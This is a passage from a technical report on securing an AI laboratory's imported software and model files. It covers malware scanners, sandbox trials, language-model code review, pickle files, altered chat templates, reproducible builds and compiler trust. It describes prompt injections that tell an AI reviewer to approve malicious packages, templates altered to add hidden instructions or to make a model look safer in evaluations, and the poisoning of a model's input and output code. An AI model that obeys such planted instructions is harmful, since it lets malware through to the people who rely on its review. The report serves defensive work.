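The simplest scanners search for fixed patterns, such as code that unscrambles a piece of text and then runs it. Others, such as the one in *One Detector Fits All* (Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, 2025), learn from examples. That scanner counts hundreds of features of a package's Python code, including calls to 215 functions that malware often uses, and has learned which combinations are typical of malware.

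On a benchmark of 3,190 malicious and 3,368 clean packages, the scanner caught 95% of the malware with a 1% false-alarm rate. GuardDog, an open-source scanner that uses fixed rules, caught less than 7% at the same false-alarm rate. The researchers then automatically disguised the malware by encoding its text and rewriting its function calls, without changing what it did, and their scanner's detection rate fell to 24%. Training the scanner on disguised examples raised this to 87%, but the test used the same kinds of disguise as the training, and an attacker can invent others.

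They also ran the improved scanner on 37 days of new PyPI releases in spring 2025, 216 of which were malicious. For comparison, they ran it on 1,596 releases of packages that a large software company uses. The table gives the results at four settings, from most sensitive to strictest.

| False-alarm rate on PyPI | Malicious PyPI releases caught, out of 216 | False alarms on PyPI | False alarms at the company |
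| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 208 | 27,478 | 130 |
| 10% | 196 | 9,152 | 46 |
| 1% | 180 | 781 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 92 | 81 | 0 |

The company's packages caused far fewer false alarms than PyPI's as a whole. At the 10% setting, the scanner flagged less than 3% of the company's packages. A laboratory that mostly imports established packages could therefore use a sensitive setting, and the 100 false alarms in the example above may be too high an estimate. But nobody attacked the company's packages during the trial, so it doesn't show how often the scanner would detect a compromised release of an established package.

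The malware in the live test was mostly mass-produced. The researchers sorted the 92 packages caught at the strictest setting into 22 campaigns, with nearly identical code within each, and most of the packages were password stealers. In 35 of the 92, the malicious code was in `setup.py`, a build file that never runs for an operator who accepts only wheels. For such an operator, the detection rate partly measures protection against attacks that the wheels-only rule already blocks.

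Compiled code is harder to scan. In *A Study of Malware Prevention in Linux Distributions*, Vu, Dunlap and colleagues (2024) inserted simple malware into 30 open-source projects and scanned them with VirusTotal, which flagged 21 when given the source code but only 9 when given the built Linux packages. It also flagged 59 of 1,855 clean source projects and 13 of 1,862 clean built packages. A more sensitive tool, OSS-Detect-Backdoor, caught 29 of 30 samples of known malware but also flagged 59% of the clean projects.

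Comparing a release with the previous one lets a reviewer ignore anything that was already there. Wolfi, a Linux distribution from the security company Chainguard, scans every update this way and blocks any that raises a new serious alert until a person has checked it. In a test by Vu and colleagues, three of whom work for Chainguard, Wolfi's scanner flagged 4 of 10 updates that added malware and 8 of 30 that did not.

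### Trial runs in a sandbox

A sandbox trial avoids the problem of disguised code, because malware has to unscramble itself before it can run. The operator installs the package on a disposable machine and records which files it opens, which programs it starts and which servers it contacts. In *eDySec*, Mehedi, Jurdak and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to recognise malware from such recordings. They used 14,271 PyPI packages, about half of them malicious, and the network classified 99% of the test packages correctly.

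Real imports contain far less malware than that. If the network wrongly flags about 1% of clean packages, it would still raise about 100 false alarms in the 10,000-package example. The dataset has more than 7,000 malicious packages, so it must also consist mostly of mass-produced malware.

A trial detects only what happens while it is running. In September 2026, an attacker added a worm (malware that can spread by itself) to MemoryOS, a package that gives AI agents a long-term memory. Antipov (2026), in *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI*, explains that the worm did nothing during installation. It ran when a program imported MemoryOS, then searched for passwords and publishing tokens. A related JavaScript package ran the worm only when a user started an AI agent and the agent used its memory. A trial that stopped after installation would have missed both. The worm could have used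 stolen tokens to publish infected versions of other packages, but there was no evidence that it had.

The Hacker News' *8 Malicious PyPI Packages Use Python Dependencies as Keys* (2026) describes a more elaborate evasion, which the security company Island uncovered. In the newest version, the attacker split the malware between two packages from different PyPI accounts. One is a working tool for reading emails, with an encrypted payload in what looks like a settings file. The other contains the code that opens this file. The key to the payload is the name of a module that is in memory only if the program has already loaded the popular web package `requests`. A scanner that tests either package alone detects nothing harmful, but a developer who uses both in an ordinary project may unlock the payload.

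Once unlocked, the malware creates a `.pth` file, so removing the package doesn't stop it. It then downloads further code, which an air gap would block.

AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* lists other signs that malware now checks for before acting, such as a realistic username, a plausible time since the last restart and a history of local files. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, sells a scanner and gives no figures for how common these checks are. It describes a real JavaScript package, typo-crypto, in which the malware ran only if a program gave it an input that began with certain digits. A sandbox would be very unlikely to supply that input by chance.

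A laboratory can make its trials much harder to evade by testing packages the way it will use them. It should install the whole lock file rather than one package at a time, then run a real training script on a machine that resembles those inside the network. Installing the whole lock file would probably have unlocked the payload that Island found, provided the script loaded `requests` first. The laboratory can also leave fake passwords and keys on the machine, since a package that reads them almost certainly has no good reason to.

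But even a realistic trial would miss the altered averaging function from the earlier example, because the function opens no unusual files and contacts no servers. A trial could also miss code that stays inactive until a certain date.

### What human review costs

In *Unveiling Malicious Logic*, Ryan, Ifti and colleagues (2025) labelled the harmful lines in 370 malicious Python packages by hand. In their pilot study, labelling one package took about 75 to 120 minutes. The packages were small, averaging about 245 lines.

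At that pace, one person would need 64 to 102 working days to read a library of 100,000 lines. This estimate is rough because labelling every harmful line is slower than looking for one, but the researchers already knew that each package was malicious, while someone reviewing a normal library wouldn't know whether it contained harmful code.

Reading only the changes is far more realistic. At the same pace, a 500-line update would take two and a half to four hours. This works only if the organisation trusts the version it already has.

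False alarms can also take up a lot of reviewers' time. Montaruli and colleagues assume that a reviewer can dismiss one in about a minute, so 100 would take less than two hours. If each package took 75 to 120 minutes, as in the labelling study, 100 would take 16 to 25 working days. A quick look may be enough when the scanner has flagged an obviously harmless line, but it would also miss a well-hidden payload.

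### Review by language models

Language models can read code much faster than people. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with different prompts and settings. Few combinations missed much malware, but in 51% of all combinations, more than half of the flagged packages were clean.

Accuracy depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Google's Gemma 4 made no mistakes when the researchers simply asked whether a package was malicious, but when they told it to explore several lines of reasoning, it did about as badly as a model that flags every package as malicious.

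OpenAI's GPT-4.1 made no mistakes in eight of its ten combinations, but the test used only 103 files, 10 of them malicious, which makes the result less impressive. A model that wrongly flags 3% of clean packages would have about a one-in-twenty chance of clearing all 93 clean files, and would raise about 300 false alarms in 10,000 clean packages. The clean packages in the test were also very short, with at most 260 lines.

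In a second test, the models had to identify the techniques in the 370 hand-labelled packages. They missed 77% of the cases in which a payload waited for some condition, and 88% of those in which working features served as a disguise. The email tool that Island found used both techniques. (The best models of late 2026 are much more capable than any of the 13, so these results probably understate what a current model can do.)

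AWS reports that reviewers used to recognise many malicious packages by their poor English, thin documentation or copied code. An attacker can now use a language model to generate thousands of lines of clean, well-documented code around a backdoor, along with a plausible project history. The model can also make every copy different, so that no fixed pattern matches them all.

AWS also expects more attackers to hide instructions in comments or documentation that tell an AI reviewer to approve the package. An organisation can remove comments and documentation before the model reads the code, and have a person check any text that seems to address a reviewer. It should not let a model approve a package by itself. The AWS post is a vendor's account, and it doesn't explain how Amazon, which develops AI models, vets the packages it imports for its own use.

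### What a seven-day wait would have kept out

The easiest form of inspection is a waiting period, which bars anyone from installing a release until it has been public for a set time. The table shows how a seven-day wait would have affected malicious releases from this and earlier sections.

| Release | Time until removal or a public warning | Would a seven-day wait have kept it out? |
| --- | --- | --- |
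| agent-framework 1.26.1 and 1.26.2 | Less than an hour | Yes |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0 | Less than two hours | Yes |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | About two and a half hours | Yes |
| Ultralytics 8.3.41 | About twelve hours | Yes |
| MemoryOS 2.0.34 | Less than a day | Yes |
| torchtriton 3.0.0 | About five days | Yes |
| xz 5.6.0 | About 34 days | No |
| typo-crypto | At least nine months | No |

Zanki (2026) published a warning about MemoryOS, *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack*, on the morning of the release, and PyPI had removed the version by 28 September at the latest. The table omits the eight packages that Island found because it is unclear how long each was online. The campaign had been running for about ten weeks when the news appeared, so some of the earlier packages could easily have stayed online past a seven-day wait.

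No scanner in the studies above has a comparable record against compromised releases of popular packages, and waiting takes almost no staff time. The operator still has to check at the end of the wait that nobody has reported or withdrawn the release. The wait should start when each file is uploaded, not when the version first appears.

The main drawback of waiting before import is that security fixes arrive late. If a laboratory transfers packages once a week, a fix normally takes up to seven days to arrive, and a seven-day wait makes that 7 to 14 days. The delay matters more on the connected staging machine than on an isolated network, where outsiders can't reach the vulnerable software. The laboratory could let urgent fixes skip the wait, but an attacker could exploit that exception. It might have let in Ultralytics 8.3.42, which replaced an infected release but was infected too. Somebody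 should read the changes in any release that skips the wait.

Waiting to install a new release can help even if every user does it, because security companies scan releases as they appear and would still discover some attacks. Discovery can also depend partly on people who install early, as in the March attack on LiteLLM, which came to light because the malware crashed a user's machine. In practice, plenty of people don't wait. AWS cites an estimate by Wiz that a compromise of two popular JavaScript packages in September 2025 affected about one in ten cloud environments within two hours.

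The objection is much stronger for a targeted attack. A payload that acts only when it finds a particular laboratory's training software will harm nobody else, so a longer wait is unlikely to reveal it. In the two cases in the table that would have outlasted a seven-day wait, the malware stayed inactive for almost everyone.

A sensible policy is therefore to delay every import, then have reviewers focus on packages that run with access to the model weights or could alter important results.

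### Model files that can run code

Model files need the same inspection as packages, because some can run code. The main risk is pickle, Python's standard format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can call almost any Python function, including one that runs system commands. Anyone who loads a malicious pickle file with Python's ordinary loader runs the attacker's code.

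PyTorch has traditionally saved models with pickle, in files whose names often end in `.pt`, `.bin` or `.pth`. (These `.pth` files are unrelated to the ones that run code when Python starts.) Since version 2.6, PyTorch's loading function, `torch.load`, has by default accepted only the few functions and object types needed to rebuild a model's weights. A program can switch this protection off with `weights_only=False`, so a reviewer should search for that setting. In versions up to 2.5.1, a flaw let a malicious file run code even with the protection on. Python's own `pickle` module and joblib, which many people use to save smaller models, have no such protection by default.

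A scanner can read a pickle file without loading it and list the functions that loading it would call. Some scanners check these functions against a list of known dangerous ones, but an attacker can look for a dangerous function that isn't on the list. Allowing only known harmless functions is safer, and this is practical for weights because rebuilding them requires only a few functions. The scanner also has to recognise pickle files by their contents. The disguised settings file in the email tool was a pickle file, and a scanner that checked only files with the usual file extensions would have skipped it. None of the studies above tested scanners on model files, so their detection rates don't apply here.

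The safetensors format, which Hugging Face developed, avoids the problem because it has no way to call a function. A safetensors file starts with the length of its header, followed by the header itself, which lists the name, number type, dimensions and position of each block of weights. The rest of the file is just the numbers. To run code, an attacker would need to exploit a bug in the program that reads the file. Many models are already available as safetensors, and an organisation can convert the others. Conversion requires loading the original pickle file once, so it should happen on a disposable machine.

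### Custom code and altered templates

Safetensors protects only the weights, and a model usually comes with other files. Some models need custom Python code, which their publishers supply with the weights. Hugging Face's Transformers library runs this code only if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`, but many models come with instructions to set it. The code then runs with all the user's permissions.

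An operator should read such code and pin it to an exact revision, as with any other package. A model's settings can also point to code in a second repository, in which case the operator has to pin and import both repositories.

Prompt templates are easier to overlook. A chat model's template turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads, adding markers to show who wrote what. Transformers fills in these templates with Jinja2, in a restricted mode meant to stop them from running other code. Even in this mode, an attacker could make a template add a hidden instruction to every conversation, or only to those that contain a certain word. The weights would still match their published hash, and the change would still work behind an air gap. In a safety evaluation, an added instruction to refuse dangerous requests could make a model look safer than it is.

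Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) studied a related attack on the program that handles a model's input and output in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*. They hid a marker in the program and put matching codes in its settings file. If both were present and unaltered, the program changed the model's answers, for instance by adding text at the start. A reviewer who read only one of the two files would have struggled to see what the attack did. The researchers tested it on fifteen language and vision models without changing any weights.

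The full version of this attack is harder to carry out on an isolated network because it also needs a secret key, which is in neither file and must be supplied when the program runs. An outside attacker would need an insider or another imported package to supply it. The simpler versions, which put the trigger in just one of the files, don't need the key, but Arif and colleagues consider them easy to detect.

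To guard against altered templates, an organisation should record the hash of every file that comes with a model, not just the weights, and compare these hashes with those of the developer's copies. Many models on public sites are copies that other people have converted or compressed, and these may come with a different template. An engineer can also run a few sample conversations through the template and read the text the model would receive. This takes a few minutes and would reveal an instruction added to every conversation. An instruction triggered by a certain word would appear only if a sample contained that word, so someone should also read the template itself.

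## Rebuilding packages from source

An organisation can read a package's source code and compile it itself instead of trying to inspect a compiled wheel. It can then use its own build, or compare it with the published one to see whether anything was added during the build process. In 2020, attackers got into the build system of the software company SolarWinds and added code that was not in the source, and the company signed the result with its official keys. A clean build from the same source would have differed from the signed version.

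### Building the same package twice

A build is reproducible if anyone who uses the same source, tools and instructions gets a bit-for-bit identical file. To check a published package, a rebuilder works through five steps:

1. Find the exact revision of the repository that the release came from.
2. Recreate the build environment, with the same versions of the compiler and every other build tool. Debian keeps a `.buildinfo` file for each package that lists them.
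3. Build the package in at least two separate places, ideally on machines that different people run.
4. Compare the hashes of the results with the hash of the published file.
5. If the hashes differ, unpack the files and find out why.

If the rebuilt package's hash matches the published one, the published file contains exactly what the source and build tools produce. The rebuilder does not have to trust the publisher's machines, accounts or signatures.

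A mismatch is harder to interpret, since it usually has an innocent cause. Most investigators start with diffoscope, a program that unpacks archives, including nested ones, and shows where two files differ. The survey *reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026) gives the example of two Java packages that differ only in a timestamp, which is from Tuesday in one and Wednesday in the other.

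### Why honest builds differ

| Cause | What changes | Usual cure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | Archives and compiled files store the time of the build | Set `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH`, which gives build tools a fixed time to use |
| File order | File systems list a folder's files in different orders, and archives keep that order | Sort the files before packing them |
| Paths | Compilers store the name of the folder they worked in | Build in the same folder everywhere, or have the compiler leave the name out |
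| Permissions | Archives store each file's permissions, which depend on the user's settings | Give every file fixed permissions |
| Parallelism | Tasks that run side by side finish in a different order each time | Sort their results, or run one task at a time |

Any one of these is enough to change the hash. `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH` helps only if every tool in the build reads it. The program strip-nondeterminism removes details like timestamps after the build. Developers can also look for problems in advance with disorderfs, which shuffles the order of files.

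Small differences between wheels look bigger than they are because each wheel contains a file called RECORD, which lists the hashes of its other files. If a newer version of a build tool changes only the line that gives the tool's name and version, a hash in RECORD changes too.

### How many packages come out identical

Published rates vary widely, partly because researchers have measured different things.

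Debian has the best record for software that people download. Its rebuilders take each package that Debian distributes, recreate the original build environment from the `.buildinfo` file and compare the results. Levsen (2026) reports in *reproduce.debian.net* that 97.2% of packages for ordinary PCs in Debian's next release matched in May 2026. In the project's first mass rebuild, in 2013, only 24% of packages were reproducible, and volunteers have since fixed thousands of bugs one at a time. Debian now keeps most new packages out of its testing version if they are not reproducible, and it also blocks updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible. Debian (2026) allows exceptions if a maintainer explains why they can't fix the problem.

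The rate was only 82.7% for security updates to the current stable release, which are the updates an operator is most likely to rush across an air gap. Just 15 source packages accounted for the shortfall.

Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025), in *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, studied Nix, which builds each package from a precise recipe. They rebuilt 709,816 packages from 17 snapshots of its collection, taken between 2017 and 2023, and compared them with the files that Nix's servers had originally built. Apart from a dip in 2020, between 69% and 91% matched, and the rate rose over time. The rate for Python packages was 6% in June 2020, because an update to pip had changed how pip compiled Python files, and reached 98.28% in April 2023.

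PyPI packages appear much less reproducible. In *An Empirical Study on Reproducible Packaging in Open-Source Ecosystems*, Benedetti, Solarin and colleagues built each of 4,000 randomly sampled PyPI packages repeatedly on the same machine while varying conditions such as the time and file permissions. Only 12.2% were identical every time. After small patches to the packaging tools, 98% were, and packages with compiled parts did about as well as the rest.

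The researchers compared their builds only with each other, so the 98% does not mean that anyone could reproduce 98% of the wheels on PyPI. They cite an earlier comparison in which only about 30% of Debian's published packages matched their rebuilds, even though over 95% passed laboratory tests.

In *No Snake Oil*, Dietrich and White (2026) ran two automatic rebuilding tools, Oracle's Macaron and Google's OSS Rebuild, on 10,449 releases of popular pure-Python packages, which have no compiled parts. They then compared the rebuilds with the published wheels.

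| | Macaron | OSS Rebuild |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Releases it could build at all | 68.0% | 56.5% |
| Of those, identical to the wheel on PyPI | 15.4% | 19.1% |
| Identical wheels as a share of all 10,449 releases | 10.5% | 10.8% |

Nix does much better with Python packages because it keeps an exact record of how it built them. *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI*, a 2026 blog post, points out that neither wheels nor source distributions record which source code they came from. A wheel can include a list of the tools that built it, but a source distribution has no place for one. A rebuilder has to guess the missing details, and Macaron failed most often because it could not identify the repository.

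Even a genuine provenance attestation can lead to the wrong source. For version 1.5.2 of freezegun, a testing package, Macaron used the revision named in the attestation. That revision had started the release job, but a later revision changed the version number, so Macaron built version 1.5.1. Macaron's developers have since fixed the problem.

### Ignoring harmless differences

A laboratory that investigated every mismatch would have to check more than four-fifths of the packages it rebuilt. Dietrich and White therefore wrote daleq4py, a program that ignores differences that should not affect how a package behaves, such as comments, line endings and the names of well-known build tools. Among rebuilds whose source code matched the published wheel, it accepted 60.2% of Macaron's and 78.9% of OSS Rebuild's.

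Those are 34% and 42% of all 10,449 releases. This is a big improvement on one in ten, but most releases still have no confirmed match. Anyone using the program must also trust its rules, since a bad rule could hide a malicious change. The researchers reviewed them by hand but have no computer-checked proof that the rules are safe.

### What OSS Rebuild covers

*Introducing OSS Rebuild* (Suozzo, 2025) describes a Google service that rebuilds packages without any work from their maintainers. The service works out the build instructions from published information, builds the package on Google's machines and compares the result with the published file, ignoring details such as how the archive is compressed. If the two match, Google publishes signed provenance that meets SLSA Level 3. An operator can carry that record across an air gap with the package.

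Google's *OSS Rebuild* covers only the most popular packages, according to its project page. At one count, it had records for about 5,000 of the hundreds of thousands of packages on PyPI. Neither OSS Rebuild nor Macaron builds releases with compiled parts, which rules out PyTorch and tokenizers. Dietrich and White had to leave out 1,731 of the 12,180 releases on their original list for this reason.

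Suozzo writes that OSS Rebuild will not publish a record for a package that contains code missing from the public repository. But a missing record is a useful warning only if the package normally has one. OSS Rebuild could not build LiteLLM 1.83.13, which was released between LiteLLM's two compromises, because it did not support the project's build tool. If the build tool was still unsupported in October 2026, the lack of a record for the malicious version 1.107.0 would have looked normal.

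Suozzo also suggests that the service could detect backdoors like the one in xz from unusual activity during the build. This is plausible because the xz build unpacked test files for no good reason, but the announcement includes no test of this detection method.

### PyTorch and Nvidia's closed libraries

An organisation can compile PyTorch from its public source code. Matching the official wheel byte for byte is much harder, because the build depends on many compiled libraries and tools. None of the studies above gives a reproducibility rate for PyTorch. A laboratory that wants to trace its copy of PyTorch to source should expect to use its own build rather than confirm that the official wheel matches the source.

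Even rebuilding packages from source can't trace everything. Of the thirteen Nvidia libraries that PyTorch 2.6.0 installs, a few have public source code, including NCCL, which moves data between graphics chips. The libraries that do most of the heavy calculation, such as cuBLAS and cuDNN, are available only as compiled files. Nvidia's compiler for graphics chips, nvcc, is also closed-source. The open-source compiler Clang can replace part of it, but Nvidia's closed-source assembler, ptxas, or its graphics driver must still produce the final instructions for the chip. Triton is open source, but its wheel includes a copy of ptxas.

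The laboratory can check that these files are the ones Nvidia published. It can also run the same calculations with an open-source library on an ordinary processor and compare the answers, allowing for small rounding differences. The comparison would expose an error that is always present, but probably not one that appears only under certain conditions, like the errors that fast16 introduced.

Building PyTorch without support for graphics chips avoids Nvidia's code, but the result is far too slow to train a large model. AMD's software for its graphics chips is mostly open source, so a laboratory that uses those chips can rebuild more of its software, though not the chips' firmware.

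### What a rebuild would have shown in each attack

The results for the Python packages below follow from where investigators found the malicious code, not from actual rebuilds.

| Release | Clean build from the public repository | Limits of the comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| torchtriton 3.0.0 | Differs | The genuine versions were numbered 2.0.0, so the rebuilder would find no matching source |
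| Ultralytics 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 | Differs | A build that reused the poisoned cache could match |
| Ultralytics 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 | Differs | The repository had no corresponding release |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | Differs | No tag marked the source |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0 | Differs | A build that followed the project's release instructions to the malicious repository could match |
| agent-framework 1.26.1 | Differs | No tag marked the source |
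| xz 5.6.0 | Differs, but only if the build meets the backdoor's conditions | A build from the release archive would match |

A rebuild from the right repository would therefore have exposed every Python release in the table, including LiteLLM 1.107.0 and the first two Ultralytics versions, even though these probably or certainly had genuine attestations. In several cases, the rebuilder would have noticed even sooner that there was no matching source to build.

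For a pure-Python package, comparing files is often enough. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a post by Mozilla.ai, which develops a competitor to LiteLLM, notes that LiteLLM's source on GitHub stayed clean throughout the March attack. It recommends unzipping the wheel and comparing it with the tagged source. An unexpected `.pth` file, like the one in version 1.82.8, would be easy to spot.

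The source has to come from the repository, not from the source distribution on PyPI. An attacker who controls the build can put the same malicious code in both the source distribution and the wheel, and a wheel rebuilt from that source distribution would match the published one.

Debian's rebuilders made essentially this mistake with xz. Benedetti and colleagues explain that the rebuilders used the same release archive as the original build, so they reproduced the backdoor. A newer Debian service, Debaudit, checks the earlier step, whether Debian's source packages are faithful to their origin.

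In *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, Malka (2025) built the xz 5.6.1 library once from the release archive and once from the GitHub source. The two copies were identical because the backdoor installed itself only in certain kinds of Linux package, which Nix doesn't make. Malka then set a variable that the backdoor looked for and rebuilt the library. This time the copy from the archive was 258 kilobytes instead of 210 and contained one of the backdoor's functions.

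Malka would have had no reason to set that variable without knowing about the backdoor. A laboratory that runs Debian should therefore use a Debian package build for the comparison, not whatever build is most convenient.

Some projects, including PostgreSQL, make the release archive itself reproducible, so anyone can generate it from the repository and check that it matches. *Verified Reproducible Tarballs* (2025) points out that reviewers could then spend their time on the source code instead of differences between archives. The maintainers have to do this work, so an importer can't count on it being done.

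### Thompson's compromised compiler

All these comparisons assume that the compiler has not been compromised. In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, explained how a compiler could put a backdoor in a program whose source code is clean.

Thompson first changed a C compiler so that it added a backdoor whenever it compiled the Unix login program. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have seen this change, so Thompson added a second one, which made the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both changes whenever it compiled a new version of itself. Thompson could then delete both changes from the source. The source code of the login program and the compiler was now clean, but every new compiler was still malicious because a malicious compiler had built it.

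*Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) reports that Thompson carried out his compiler attack on another group at Bell Labs, which never noticed. The idea came from an earlier security review of the Multics operating system.

Ordinary rebuilding doesn't help against this attack. Everyone who follows the procedure uses the same compiler version, so every build contains the same backdoor and the hashes match. Pure-Python packages are also at risk, because a compromised build tool can add code to a wheel as it packs the files.

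### Wheeler's second compiler

Wheeler's answer is to check the suspect compiler with a different one. Suppose the suspect compiler is called A, and its source code is available. The other compiler, T, comes from a different project. The check has three steps:

1. Compile A's source code with A itself. If the result is not identical to A, its build is not reproducible, and somebody has to fix that first.
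2. Compile A's source code with T. The result, called B, has different bytes from A, since T translates code in its own way. But it should behave exactly as A's source code says A should.
3. Compile A's source code with B, then compare the result with A.

If A has no backdoor, A and B do the same job, so they should turn the same source code into identical files. If A contains a hidden backdoor that keeps copying itself, the files differ, because A was not used in steps 2 and 3 and could not pass the backdoor on.

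T can be slow, and can even contain malicious code, as long as that code would not reproduce A's backdoor in this test. To pass the test, an attacker would have to compromise two unrelated compilers in compatible ways. Wheeler demonstrated the method on tcc, a small C compiler, using the widely used compiler GCC as T.

A match shows only that A corresponds to its source code, which may contain a backdoor. Wheeler also warns of an attacker who puts malicious code into the source of one version and removes it in the next. The backdoor can survive in the compiled program, and a reviewer who reads only the latest source won't see it. The check therefore needs repeating for every version, or at least regularly.

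Nobody outside Nvidia can use the method on nvcc or ptxas, because it needs the compiler's source code.

### Building everything from 357 bytes

A more thorough approach, called bootstrapping, starts with a program so small that a person can check every byte, rather than with a large compiled compiler. That program builds a simple assembler, which builds a better one, and so on until the tools can build a modern C compiler and everything else. Malka's article describes how the developers of Guix, a system similar to Nix, got the starting program down to 357 bytes. Nix's developers were adapting it in 2025.

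With this approach, the build chain no longer starts with a large compiled compiler, which is where Thompson hid his backdoor. But people still have to review the source code at each stage, and the first program runs on an existing processor and operating system, either of which could be compromised.

The early stages can also force developers to accept files they would rather avoid. Nix needs xz very early, to unpack the source code of other basic tools. Building xz from its repository requires Autoconf, which in Nix's chain depends on xz. Nix's developers avoided this circular dependency by using the maintainers' release archive. That is how the backdoored version got into NixOS, the Linux distribution based on Nix, though the backdoor was inactive there.

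### How independent the rebuilders are

Suppose an attacker has a probability *p* of compromising any one rebuilder, and a laboratory accepts a package only if all *n* rebuilders get the same hash. If the rebuilders are independent, the attacker compromises all of them with probability *pⁿ*. With *p* at 5% and three rebuilders, that probability is one in 8,000.

Suppose that all the rebuilders use the same compiler, which the attacker compromises with probability *q*. The attacker succeeds by compromising either the compiler or every rebuilder, so the probability of success becomes *q* + (1 − *q*)*pⁿ*. The table uses invented figures of 5% for *p* and 1% for *q*.

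| Rebuilders | Chance of an undetected attack with nothing shared | Chance with a shared compiler |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 5.95% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.25% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 1.01% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 1.00% |

When rebuilders share a compiler, adding a third reduces the risk only a little, and adding a fifth barely reduces it at all. The risk can't fall below 1%, no matter how many rebuilders there are.

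Existing rebuilders use many of the same tools. Levsen counts five or six installations that rebuild Debian packages, all of which run a program called rebuilderd. Reproducible Builds (2026), the project that coordinates much of this work, describes rebuilderd as a server that monitors Linux distributions' official packages. The installations also all use the compiler versions listed in Debian's `.buildinfo` files, because otherwise their output would not be identical. Malka and colleagues likewise took the tools for their 709,816 builds from Nix's own store of ready-made files. These rebuilds are good at detecting an attack on one build machine, but detecting an attack on the shared tools requires Wheeler's method or bootstrapping the tools.

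The number of rebuilders still matters. Levsen asked the audience at a Debian conference to set up more of them, adding, "do you really want to put all your trust in me". *Lila* (Malka and Engelen, 2026) describes a system in which volunteers who build Nix packages sign the resulting hashes and send them to a shared database, which has collected more than 150,000 reports. One central server stores the reports. An attacker who controlled it couldn't forge a volunteer's signature but could hide a report that disagreed with the others.

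The laboratory also has to decide what to do when rebuilders disagree. If it accepts any result that two of the three agree on, an attacker needs to compromise only two, and the chance of success when the rebuilders share nothing rises from 0.0125% to about 0.7%. If it requires all three to agree, there is a 14% chance that at least one is compromised and can block a good package. For an isolated network, a delayed package is usually less of a problem than a compromised one.

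### Building once inside the isolated network

A laboratory can protect itself from a malicious wheel by bringing in reviewed source code from the repository and building the package inside the isolated network, instead of installing the published wheel. This would have kept out the malicious code in every Python release in the table of attacks, provided the laboratory did not copy a poisoned cache or follow LiteLLM's altered release instructions. The method does not require a matching hash, so it also works for the many packages whose builds are not reproducible.

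Comparing a rebuilt package with the publisher's can reveal an attack on the publisher, and it also checks the laboratory's own build machine. If the laboratory builds once and compares the result with nothing, malware on that machine can alter every package without being noticed. A sensible compromise is to build most packages once, and to build those that handle model weights or important results again on a second, separately installed machine. Because the laboratory controls both builds, it can use the same time, paths and tools for each, so a mismatch will have far fewer innocent explanations than a mismatch with the publisher's package.

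Rebuilding requires modest computing time. Dietrich and White ran both tools on all 10,449 releases in about 24 days on a single Apple computer, or a little over three minutes per release. The bigger demand is on staff time. If a laboratory imports 500 packages and automatic builds fail as often as Macaron's did, engineers will have to deal with 160 failures. At a guessed hour each, that is four weeks of work for one person. Many of those failures should be quick to fix, since a person can often find a repository that Macaron couldn't. Reviewing the source code would take far longer than building it.

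*Reproducible Builds* (2024), a blog post, argues that reproducible builds have no effect on supply-chain security and take a great deal of time, energy and resources. The table of attacks contradicts the claim about security. The objection about time and resources is more convincing for a single laboratory, which gets most of the protection from building packages itself and has little reason to spend weeks matching someone else's timestamps.

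A package built inside the network has a different hash from the one on PyPI, so published hashes and attestations do not apply to it. The laboratory has to sign its own builds and put their hashes in its lock files. It also has to bring in the build tools, which need the same scrutiny as the packages. The build should run on a disposable machine, because it executes the package's own code.

Old packages can become impossible to build when a tool or source code disappears from the internet. *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (2026), a study of a catalogue of open-source Android apps, found that apps became much harder to rebuild over time. Malka and colleagues could rebuild more than 99% of even the oldest Nix packages in their study, because Nix had kept the source code and tools. A laboratory should store both alongside every package it builds, so that it can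 rebuild the package years later if somebody questions it.

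## Limiting what imported code can reach and change

A poisoned package that has passed every check runs with the same permissions as the program that imports it. In a training job, it can read the training data and change the model's weights, because the job has to do both. Even with no outside connection, it could falsify training or results, plant a hidden behaviour in a model, or store private data in a model that the organisation later releases. Researchers have demonstrated all three in experiments, but no poisoned package is publicly known to have done any of them in an AI developer's isolated network.

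### Tampered random numbers

Training uses many random numbers to set the model's starting weights, order the data and split the examples into training and test sets. Programs get these numbers from a generator, an algorithm that turns a starting value, called the seed, into a long sequence that looks random.

*DiffusionHijack* (You, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested what a malicious package could do by replacing the generator that supplies an image model's random noise. The model gradually turns this noise into a picture that fits the user's prompt. The researchers substituted noise they had chosen in three versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image model, and compared images on a scale where 1 means identical.

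When the user typed a prompt the attacker had prepared for, the model produced exactly the attacker's chosen image in all 100 trials for each version. Without tampering, images scored about 0.18 for the two older versions and 0.40 for the newest. The attacker had much less control over prompts they had not prepared for, with scores of 0.22 to 0.28, compared with 0.07 to 0.11 for untampered random numbers. The model's weights never changed, so checking their hash would not have revealed the tampering.

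You et al. call the attack "inherently undetectable", but a user who ran the same prompt twice would get the same picture. Identical pictures are less suspicious in research, where people often fix the seed so that they can repeat an experiment.

As a defence, the researchers took the noise from a hardware card that generates random numbers from a quantum process. The pictures became as varied as before, and preparing the noise took less than a millisecond per image. This worked because the noise went straight to the model, bypassing the function they had replaced. But a package that can replace one function can probably also replace the one that reads the card, which the experiment did not test.

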